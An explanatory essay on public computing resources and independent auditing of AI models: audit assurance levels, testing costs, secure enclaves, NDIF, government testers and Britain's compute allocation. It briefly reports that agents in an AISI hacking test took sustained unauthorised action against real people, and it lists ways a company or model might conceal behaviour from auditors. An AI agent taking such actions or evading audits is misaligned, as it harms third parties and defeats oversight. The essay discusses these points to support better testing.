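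Access to a model's weights and internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, allows the most powerful technical tests. Testers can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and use this to find harmful prompts in far fewer attempts than guessing would take. They can also find an internal signal that accompanies a behaviour and change it to see whether the behaviour changes. Casper and colleagues point out that testers can do almost all of this without a copy of the weights if the developer lets them run any computation they like on a model that stays on its own machines. But nobody can yet fully interpret a large model's internals, and testers cannot tell from them which training documents produced a behaviour.

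Testers need internal documents and staff interviews to check whether a company ran the tests it reported, left out bad results, or ignored its own release policy. The documents include training data, code, test results, incident reports and records of who approved a release. Without this access, outside testers can't answer these questions, however much computing power they have. Documents are weak evidence of how the model behaves, though, and a dishonest company can leave some out. A developer can also provide documents without the model's weights, or the reverse.

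### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors need more time and access, and they rely less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with visible reasoning and filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
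| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, all safeguards removable, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
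| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspection, unannounced visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The scheme improves on the 2024 argument mainly by auditing the company. A tester may examine one model perfectly and still misjudge the risk, because the company may use a more powerful version internally with fewer restrictions, or change a filter the week after the test. It may also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, in which case a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the tester approved.

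In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might be possible in 2027 if serious funding began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Some of them work for organisations that would gain business or influence if developers followed these recommendations, including METR, a non-profit that reviews frontier models. Their table is still useful to people who distrust the recommendations, because it shows how few conclusions a three-week test can support.

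They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. At AAL-3 they would not let the audited company pay the auditor, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, and a public fund is an obvious candidate. However, they want private auditors to do the work and do not want to depend entirely on governments for expertise.

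### What a large test costs

Testing has become more expensive because models now do long tasks. An agent is a model that works through many steps with software tools, for example by reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes. The tester pays for all the text the agent reads and writes. *EarlyEval* (2026) put the cost of one pass through a standard set of programming tasks at several hundred dollars, and through a set that also involves images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it listed. Such costs affect how carefully researchers test. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, ran each model once. It suggested that an earlier benchmark had done the same partly because a run could cost thousands of dollars.

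Long research tasks cost even more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026. It estimated an average cost per task of $89.90 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, $16.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $4.30 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A tester with 100 tasks of this kind might want to know whether a model does better with its safeguards off. If the model succeeds about half the time, running each task once with safeguards on and once with them off gives a difference with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily look like chance. Running each task five times under each condition reduces the standard error to about 3 points, which is enough to detect the gap. Those 1,000 runs would cost $89,900 for Opus 4.7, $16,500 for GPT-5.5 or $4,300 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A $1,000 credit would pay for only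 11 of the runs on Opus 4.7. These totals exclude pay for the people who design the tasks and read the results.

A tester can save money by stopping each agent sooner, but this can change the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that agents score higher when they are allowed more computing. Across seven benchmarks, success rates rose by as much as 25 per cent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Newer models gained the most. A poorly funded tester may therefore report that a model cannot do something dangerous when it only ran out of computing, and this error would be largest for the newest models, which matter most.

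Better methods can lower the cost of testing. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and halting the run once the prediction is certain enough. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. These tools suit routine comparisons, but a tester looking for a rare and dangerous success has more reason to let the agent finish.

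The form of public support matters as well as the amount. Testers cannot use GPU-hours on a national supercomputer to run Opus 4.7, because it is a closed model, so they need cash or credits for those runs. GPU-hours can support the rest of the work, such as running the simulated computers that an agent attacks, using other models to grade its answers, and testing open-weight models. Testers can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, since some attacks work on both.

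Without public support, testing tends to move to organisations with capital. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking costs were rising overall, even though the price of a given level of performance was falling. It argued that this had priced many academics out of benchmarking and led to the emergence of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish some results but keep other data private.

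### Secure facilities and shared software

More money will not persuade a developer to give outsiders its weights, because if they leaked, it would lose its product and criminals could get a model without safeguards. A secure facility would let testers examine the model while the developer kept control of it. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a separate team studies confidential records but cannot take them away. The testers might work on monitored computers at the developer's offices, or use a remote system that returns results but blocks the export of weights.

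The developer should not be able to see the tests either, because it could train its next model to pass them. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that hide data and programs even from the machine's owner, address both problems. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and AISI on NVIDIA's H100 chips. It has so far worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use, so the results are promising but do not show that it could handle a frontier model.

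Testers must also protect the outside world from the model. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment and says that work remains. A small university group running similar tests on rented machines would face the same danger with fewer staff to notice it. This is a strong argument for a few well-guarded public facilities, although the AISI incident shows that a government laboratory can also fail to contain the agents it tests.

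Shared software is the cheapest of the three things public infrastructure can add. AISI released Inspect, its program for running tests on language models, in April 2024 and has since published dozens of ready-made tests for it. Researchers who use Inspect don't have to write new code to connect each model, record its actions and score its answers. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that do scientific work, runs on Inspect, but its developers found that Inspect recorded how much text a model used and not what it cost. They built a tool that calculates costs from a fixed list of prices, so that costs from different years can be compared. In 2026 AISI also published Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long run.

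### GovAI's plan for the NAIRR to host models

Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, proposed a more ambitious facility in 2022, while the NAIRR Task Force was still drafting its plan. Their paper, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, predicted that developers would increasingly keep their best models behind an application programming interface (API), through which other people's programs send requests. Academics with free chips and data would then still lack the models most worth studying. The paper recommended that the NAIRR provide "structured access", which lets researchers study a model under set conditions without receiving a copy.

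The NAIRR would build one platform for many models. Some would run on its own machines and others on the machines of their developers, who might want more control. A researcher would write an experiment once and compare the results across models. The platform would support fine-tuning and work on model internals as well as ordinary prompting. Researchers could use their NAIRR compute allocation on any of these models, including those hosted by companies, so the allocation would work partly as a voucher.

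Access would depend on the risk. Researchers would get most models easily but would have to apply for those with a high potential for misuse, and the platform could restrict what they asked or changed. Staff would monitor use for suspicious patterns, such as someone generating political messages in bulk. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* applied the same idea to training by proposing additional review for anyone who wanted a large amount of NAIRR compute.

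The economic argument was that studying a model cost far less than making one. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a recent study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 had used less than $100 of compute. For about $9.5 million, roughly the cost of training one large model at the time, the government could give each of the country's 19,000 or so doctoral students in AI enough for five such studies. The argument still holds for research that needs only short answers, but it is now weaker for research on agents. The bias study involved perhaps 10,000 short prompts and replies, which cost about $24, while the 1,000 runs on Opus 4.7 would cost almost 4,000 times as much.

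Anderljung and colleagues recognised that getting access to models would be the hardest part. They suggested that developers might take part for their reputation or because outsiders would find faults in their models, and that the NAIRR could pay them. The NAIRR could also expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to share it through the platform, and the government could require access to its own high-stakes models. The researchers advised starting with academics, who had fewer commercial reasons to refuse, and approaching companies once the platform worked. Companies could still refuse to join, and those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. A developer that could leave at any time would also have some influence over what the platform allowed.

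Parts of the design now exist separately. The NAIRR offers credits for some commercial services. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago launched a service that runs a range of language and science models on its supercomputers for researchers across the country, Collins (2026) reported for the laboratory in *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science*. The service is mainly meant to help scientists use models to analyse data and test ideas, whereas GovAI wanted people to study the models themselves.

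### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service for experiments on open-weight models, comes closest to the part of GovAI's plan about model internals. NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million for it, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, supplies NDIF's machines.

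NDIF's designers found that researchers were studying models far weaker than the best available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) covers 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open-weight models were already available, so a shortage of models cannot fully explain this. A model with 530 billion parameters has to run across several connected machines, and few academic groups have the engineers to manage that.

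Researchers write their experiments for NDIF with a free program called NNsight. One example experiment gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of its internal values, about halfway through its layers, to 10. This makes the model invert its meaning and produce a word such as "lie". Before the code runs, NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a list of operations with connections that read values from the model's computation or write new values into it. NNsight sends the graph as a small text file to NDIF, which passes it to the machines that hold the model. Those machines carry out the operations at the right points in the calculation. The researcher gets back only the values marked for saving in the code.

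Researchers who share a copy of a model cannot affect one another's results, because each experiment changes only the calculation for its own request, not the stored weights. Garçon, an internal tool Anthropic had built for similar work, let users run any code they liked, which made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. On an ordinary research cluster, researchers have to load the model themselves, which takes longer for larger models. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay and was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

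The service is now open and free to researchers and teachers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Others can run the software on their own machines, and *eDIF* (2025) describes a European version.

In principle, NDIF could do the same for closed models. David Bau, a Northeastern computer scientist who worked on NDIF and was one of Casper's co-authors, described it in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) as a middle way between secrecy and irreversible release. He proposed limiting how much data could leave the system. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. If all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need the entire allowance for 200 days to copy the model, which would give the host plenty of time to notice. Most experiments return far less data, so the limit would hardly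 affect honest researchers.

But a download limit protects only the weights. To prepare an experiment, NNsight needs an outline of the model that gives the number and size of its layers and how they connect. Developers of closed models often keep this secret too, and the values that researchers read out could reveal more about how the model works. A company might also worry about what researchers would publish. NDIF's funding from NSF covers research on models with public weights, and the host can offer only models whose providers allow it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the system for closed models and encourage them to do so, but companies lack a reason to agree.

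For now, NDIF is useful for developing tests and training people who might one day apply them to closed models, but it cannot determine whether a particular closed model contains a backdoor.

### What government testers do

Government bodies have got further with closed models because developers show them things they do not show academics. Britain's AISI, now part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers, which are worth more than £1.5 billion and shared with other users.

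The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives AISI a guaranteed share of the AIRR and lets the institute decide how to use it. The listed purposes are evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and analysing frontier risks. A guaranteed share matters because a tester working to a release date cannot wait for an open call. AISI can also use the machines to test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In 2026 it found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

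In the United States, CAISI relies on agreements with developers. On May 5, 2026, it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for joint research and testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the agreements, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, adds that CAISI can also assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Access to such versions is the second level described above, and outside academics rarely get it. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

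Under these arrangements, the two bodies don't depend on developers for money, but they still need the developers' consent. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Government testers also answer to political leaders, whose interests change. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements focus on national security. A researcher who wants to test whether a closed model gives worse medical advice to poorer patients would have to find access and money elsewhere.

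## The case for research outside the large companies

Doctors and health departments want to know whether a model gives poorer patients worse advice. The model's developer has less reason to find out, because those patients may never discover the problem and may not be paying for the service. A company can employ honest and excellent scientists and still neglect such questions, since it pays them mainly to improve a product. It gains little from showing that a much smaller model would do the same job, that students learn less when they use its service, or that the service works badly in a language with few paying customers. According to a submission to Britain's *Future of compute review*, whoever has large-scale compute will determine the interests and incentives that shape AI.

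Researchers outside the companies may also struggle to get the companies to consider their work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that company researchers were more likely to cite one another's papers than academics were.

Research outside the large companies also trains people. They learn to build and study large models mostly by doing it, and a doctoral student who has used only one or two chips has never had to work out why a run on several hundred failed. If universities cannot offer that experience, students will get it at a company, and many will stay there. A regulator that needs testers then has to recruit them from the firms it regulates. Smaller universities matter too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) points out that regional and mainly undergraduate institutions introduce research to many students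 who would not otherwise have considered it.

Research outside the large companies also supplies critics who don't work for them. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reported that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of academics has fallen sharply. A professor with a secure job can tell a committee that a company should delay a release, which a scientist at that company may find hard to say even if she testifies truthfully. But the professor's testimony is useful only if she knows enough about current systems.

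Academics aren't fully independent either. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers research on foundation models, the large models that other people adapt to many tasks. Among the roughly 1,000 papers that disclosed a type of funder, 85.5 per cent had government money and 29.3 per cent had corporate money, with some overlap. The NAIRR's own resources include donations from OpenAI and Microsoft, so a researcher who criticises either company might be using its credits. A government can avoid that problem by buying the machines outright, as Britain's has, though researchers who use them may then hesitate to criticise the government.

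### How wide the gap is

The usual measure is the share of important models that companies build. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Companies built 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent. Companies and universities built five together, other organisations built two, and universities alone built one. In 2024, industry's share was nearly 90 per cent, and Epoch found no notable models from academia.

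Epoch picks models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited, and a large budget helps with all three. The figure therefore shows who can build leading models, not who does research on them. Counting papers gives almost the opposite result. At eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, Hao and colleagues found 4,851 papers on foundation models with a senior author at a university and 1,425 with one at a company.

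The strong version of the case is therefore wrong to claim that only those who sell AI products study the field. But most of this research starts from a model that someone else has made. Only 13.3 per cent of the papers, including industry's, dealt with pre-training, a model's initial training. Nearly half dealt with running finished models, and another 36 per cent with adapting them. Researchers most often used models from Meta's Llama family. If Meta had kept Llama closed, much of this work would have needed a different model or would not have happened. Outsiders can study many questions about a released model, but they depend on the company to release it.

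Limited access to chips explains part of this. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Besiroglu and colleagues documented the advantages of elite institutions in the same year. More recently, Hao and colleagues found a similar figure, a median of four GPUs per accepted paper, although papers understate the real number. Where they could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46 per cent of authors had used more chips than they had reported, often for experiments they left out.

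Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extended the count to 2025 in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, using 13,921 papers from three conferences on language technology. Of the 2025 papers that gave a number of GPUs, only 11.7 per cent reported nine or more. Over five years the peak speed of the median paper's hardware rose about 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations a second to 1,248 trillion, which equals four NVIDIA A100s. The increase came mainly from researchers moving to newer chips and to groups of three to eight. These figures include company authors, who reported more hardware, so the typical academic probably had less.

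Meanwhile, the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer. At that rate it grows some 4,000-fold in five years. One of the two figures measures the speed of a set of chips, and the other measures the total work done in a training run, which can also last longer. Even so, the difference is large enough to mean that academics are falling behind while their own equipment improves.

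Universities also differ greatly in how much computing power they have. UT Austin announced in November 2025 that it would reserve more than 1,000 advanced chips for its own staff and students (*UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI*, 2025). The University of South Carolina's most recent planned expansion was 40 (*Hyperion*, 2026). Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three (*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, 2025). The gap in American research spending is also widening. Allen and Taufer report that in the latest year, spending by a computing department at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. A programme to help "academia" could therefore spend all its money on universities that already have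 plenty of computing power.

It is less clear how much the shortage damages the research. Chen and colleagues ranked each year's papers by the hardware they reported. Between 2020 and 2023, the top fifth of papers had 84 to 90 per cent of the computing capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations, and most highly cited papers came from outside that group. Researchers without a large cluster can evidently do influential work. In an older survey by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, more of them named talent than compute as what held them back. But citations cover only completed studies, so they leave out any that nobody could afford to start.

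### How Britain rations public compute

Britain's AIRR publishes its allocation rules in unusual detail, which makes it a useful example of what an outsider can get. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, offers several routes to time on the machines. In October 2026 it replaced Dawn, one of the two original supercomputers, with a new Cambridge machine called Zenith. The last column below shows how many chips an award would keep running day and night for its whole term, assuming six months for the two larger routes.

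| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Term | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized businesses | 20,000 | 3 months | About 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams from universities, companies and elsewhere | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
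| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 11 to 320 |

The Rapid Access allowance of 20,000 GPU-hours over three months (about 2,160 hours) would keep roughly nine chips running continuously. UKRI says Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, which could supply about 11.8 million GPU-hours in the same period. That would be enough for about 590 such projects if no chip were ever idle.

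University researchers, however, cannot use Rapid Access. Their standing route is Gateway, which UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes as suited to first-time users and to testing methods before a larger application. Gateway offers half as much computing time as Rapid Access, equivalent to fewer than five chips in constant use, and Isambard-AI could serve almost 1,180 such projects at once. Both totals are upper limits, because the machine also has to serve the larger awards and AISI's guaranteed share, and some chips are always idle or awaiting repair.

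A Gateway award thus supplies close to four GPUs for three months, and four is the number behind a typical published paper. The award lets a researcher with no chips do ordinary work and roughly doubles the supply of one who already has four. A project that has used more than 90 per cent of its hours can ask once for another 50 per cent. By November 2026, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page listed guidance for only Gateway and Rapid Access, so an academic who needed more than 15,000 hours had to wait for another call.

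UKRI staff briefly review each Gateway application for a new use of AI, a clear account of what the project will produce, and support for the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities. They then sort applications into three tiers. The top tier gets resources first, with a partial lottery when there are too many applicants and preference for people who have never used AIRR. Remaining hours may go to the middle tier, again partly by lottery. Successful applicants can expect access about a month after they apply.

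A lottery is a sensible way to choose among proposals that a quick review cannot reliably rank, and it gives a newcomer from a little-known university a real chance. The policy test is harder to reconcile with the case for outside research, because a government may neglect questions that don't help its programme, just as companies may neglect questions that don't help their products. The priorities, which include the health service and safer streets, are broad enough to admit most topics, but a proposal to study the harm done by the government's own use of AI could still be at a disadvantage.

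For awards of up to 1.4 million hours, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* required each applicant to review up to five other proposals. Reviewers' scores could not affect their own ranking, and applicants who missed the review deadline lost their place. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and needed more of them to make further progress. These last two requirements guard against waste but favour people who already have access. Gateway exists partly to give newcomers a record of GPU use.

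An AI for Science call described by UKRI had room for only 8 to 40 projects, based on an indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours and requests of between 200,000 and 1 million each. None of these routes pays for the researcher's time. Salmon reported in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026) that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in its first phase, though newer commitments were starting to strain it.

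### What fits the allowance

Studies of finished models fit well within a Gateway award, which provides 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. The search of Olmo's training data for reworded test questions took about 400 GPU-hours, so one award would cover 25 such searches. A model with 70 billion parameters needs two GPUs, so an award could keep two copies running for the full three months. That is plenty for experiments that alter the model's internal computations or compare the answers it gives to thousands of patients' questions.

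Groups outside the large companies can also run controlled experiments on small models. By the rule of thumb for training compute given earlier, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text takes about 417 GPU-hours. A group could train two dozen versions that differ only in their data. For example, it could test a data filter by removing a tenth, half or all of the texts on pathogens. As with Olmo, the results may not hold for much larger models.

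Training a useful language model from scratch takes more computing time than a Gateway award provides. The 7-billion-parameter model described earlier would need about 58,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six Gateway awards. The larger award routes could have covered it while they were open. The 70-billion-parameter model would need 4.4 million GPU-hours, more than three times AIRR's largest award. Even running the biggest open-weight models is difficult. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 chips just to hold its weights, and those chips would use up a Gateway award in under 17 days.

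The deadline can matter as much as the number of hours. Projects in Hao and colleagues' survey took a median of 123 days and a mean of 161, so a typical one would outlast a three-month award. A researcher can still write her paper after the hours expire, but she can't run an experiment that a reviewer requests in month six. Holders of a new British AI fellowship get 10,000 hours to learn the system, do test runs and fix technical problems before their research begins, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. Most other academics have to fit both this preparation and their research into the same number of hours.

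Some research gains little from public AI research infrastructure. A study of how nurses use a chatbot mainly needs interviewers and a hospital's permission, and research on closed models needs credits to use the developers' services.

### Which research should come first

Isambard-AI could train that 70-billion-parameter model in about 34 days if it ran nothing else. The same computing time would supply 440 Gateway projects. Whoever allocates the time has to decide whether one open model that many people can study is worth more than 440 small projects in fields from linguistics to medicine, and supporters of public compute disagree.

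Lambert wants the resources concentrated on language models. Governments started making AI policy because of ChatGPT, he wrote in Interconnects, so language models are the technology they need to govern correctly, and "fixing all of AI can come later". He feared that people with nothing to offer would use the enthusiasm for AI to promote their work, and would weaken any programme that accepted them. He wrote that computer scientists have long tended to apply new techniques to old problems and claim an improvement when the results are marginally better or even worse. An organisation with a small fraction of its rivals' resources has little to spare for such work.

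He knew the problem from Ai2, where deciding who got compute meant, in effect, telling colleagues that their work was not valuable enough. He therefore tends to oppose the phrase "democratizing AI". If a few people must choose a few projects, the process isn't democratic, and he thought it unrealistic to expect the public to control the direction of AI. He thought public programmes should support the public, and that they could do so without giving it access to all of AI.

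The programmes have mostly supported a broad range of subjects. AIRR's 2026 call for large projects gave priority to materials science, fusion energy, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". A team studying how language models reason could apply under the last heading, because it covers new algorithms. Britain does concentrate its biggest awards, but on different subjects from those Lambert would put first. His order is nearly the reverse, with large models for the hard sciences left until later.

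There are good reasons for the British choice. A better battery material or cancer treatment is useful whether or not anyone understands language models. Companies also already spend heavily on language models, while fewer will pay for fusion research. Concentrating funding on a few priorities also changes what academics study. Allen and Taufer worry that universities will hire for a handful of national priorities, and that lecturers who need grants for promotion will study what they can get funded. A programme devoted to language models would add to that pressure. Allen and Taufer also ask whether the new national facilities will serve computing research outside AI at all.

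Supporters of breadth can also point to demand. A 2026 study for the British government by the consultants Technopolis compared fields by their published research over five years. Salmon reported that AI-related work grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent. The consultants concluded that demand for compute would probably spread across many fields. The evidence is thin, because they counted references to AI in papers, which doesn't measure how many GPU-hours the work took. A historian who uses a commercial chatbot to transcribe letters adds to the count without needing a supercomputer. A field that starts with few such papers can also triple them easily.

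Humanities researchers are asking for fairly modest things. Connecting Arts and Humanities' *Co-designing AI infrastructures for the Arts and Humanities* (2026) describes a workshop in Oxford where 25 researchers, curators and others complained about a lack of time and money, data with unclear licences, and dependence on commercial tools. They wanted protected environments for copyrighted or sensitive material, and were fairly optimistic about getting hardware. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster with 18 NVIDIA H200 chips across two sites and some cheaper chips for exploratory work. The 18 H200s amount to about a third of 1 per cent of the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

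So the humanities hardly compete with Lambert for compute. His serious competitors are scientists who want hundreds of chips for months. His argument is strong for awards of that size, because each one rules out another, but much weaker for small awards. Turning away a historian who needs 500 GPU-hours would free almost no compute, and she may notice failures that a computer scientist would miss, such as a model that invents a plausible source. Shah (2026), chief executive of the British Academy, argues in *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* that technology needs public consent, which genetically modified food lost in Britain in the 1990s, and that getting value from technology means thinking about how it fits into human systems.

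A facility could give both sides much of what they want by reserving a small share of its computing hours for anyone with a competent proposal and setting firm priorities for the rest. AIRR's access routes already work roughly this way. Lambert's disagreement would be with the priorities AIRR has set for its large awards.

### Spreading compute to more places

Opening a national machine to everyone does not mean that everyone will use it. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of NSF's shared computing resources and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer. That may partly reflect where the researchers are. But Allen and Taufer, who work in Wyoming and Tennessee, also describe obstacles that free GPU-hours do not remove. They think the scarce resource is often time,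 since a lecturer with a heavy teaching load and no grants office has to write the proposal, plan the data storage and learn the system herself.

This problem is worse in states that receive so little federal research money that NSF runs a special programme for them. Allen and Taufer compared 146 leading research universities and found that the median one in those states spent $6.1 million on computing research in 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

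In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will be partnerships among state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. The hubs are meant to give researchers, students and teachers in a region more computing, data and other AI resources, and to train technical staff. Local partners can bring money that NSF doesn't have, and a hub's staff can visit a small college and help with its first project.

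The sum is small for a whole country. Shared equally among the 50 states, it would come to $2 million each, a tenth of what NSF spent on Nexus, a single machine that opened in October 2026 at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. Nexus is not one of the hubs, and it does little to favour its region, because at least 90 per cent of its capacity goes to researchers nationwide through peer review, according to Georgia Tech (2026). One early user is a team at Duke University that simulates blood flow down to individual cells. Work of that size is possible because the $20 million went into one system rather than a few chips at each of ten colleges.

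A shared cluster in South Carolina better shows what a regional facility can do. *Hyperion* describes how groups at the state university buy equipment for the cluster and get subsidised space and power. In return, everyone else on campus can use their machines for free when they are idle. The planned 40-GPU expansion was also to provide training in AI for under-served institutions across the state. Forty GPUs can't train anything near a frontier model, but if fully used they would supply about 86,000 GPU-hours every three months, more than eight Gateway awards combined. The earlier, smaller set of GPUs gave researchers somewhere to develop programs before moving them to a national machine.

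## The case for sustained open research and open models

Most outside research on large models depends on companies continuing to release them. A doctorate takes four or five years, long enough for a company to change its licence, withhold its newest models or stop making models altogether. People who want a more reliable source of support argue that companies spend too little on research whose benefits take years to appear, and that they will release fewer of their best models as those models become more valuable.

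The first claim follows from the economics of research. A company that publishes a discovery pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with its rivals. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and published it in 2017. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that Lambert started in August 2025, points out that ChatGPT and Claude both descend from it. Since a company paid for that research, the example is weak evidence that companies neglect basic research, but it helps explain why a company might keep its next discovery secret. The campaign adds that closed laboratories put most of their resources into the next model, while outside researchers pursue ideas that could matter in two, five or ten years. This is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement, and the largest companies can also afford some speculative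 work.

Research on neural networks once depended on long-term funding. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is funded largely by Canadian governments, began to support a small programme on them led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Few companies wanted the technology, and many computer scientists thought it was a dead end. Eight years later Hinton and two students won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2013 Google bought their company. The programme paid mainly for researchers' time and meetings, and the winning network was trained on two graphics cards made for video games. This history is therefore better evidence for steady funding than for a large computing cluster.

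Public computers mattered more in a recent example. LAION, a non-profit group, assembled huge collections of captioned images and trained models on them with public supercomputers in Germany and Italy. Tan and colleagues, one of whom works for LAION, say that this and similar projects led to a wave of open work that included the image generator Stable Diffusion. But LAION was making open versions of models that companies had already built, so public compute spread an existing idea to more people rather than supporting a new one until a market appeared.

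### Why a company might stop releasing its best model

Lambert made the second claim in April 2026, in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. A company that releases its strongest model gives away something it could sell, and it gives up more as models improve and training costs rise from millions of dollars to billions. He expected many companies to keep releasing small models that customers can adapt to narrow tasks, but fewer and fewer to release models near the frontier. Chinese start-ups such as Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai would face this pressure first. Nvidia could keep releasing them longer because open models help it sell chips. But it might decide that its Nemotron models compete with its biggest customers, lose the chip profits that fund the models, or keep the best models for itself.

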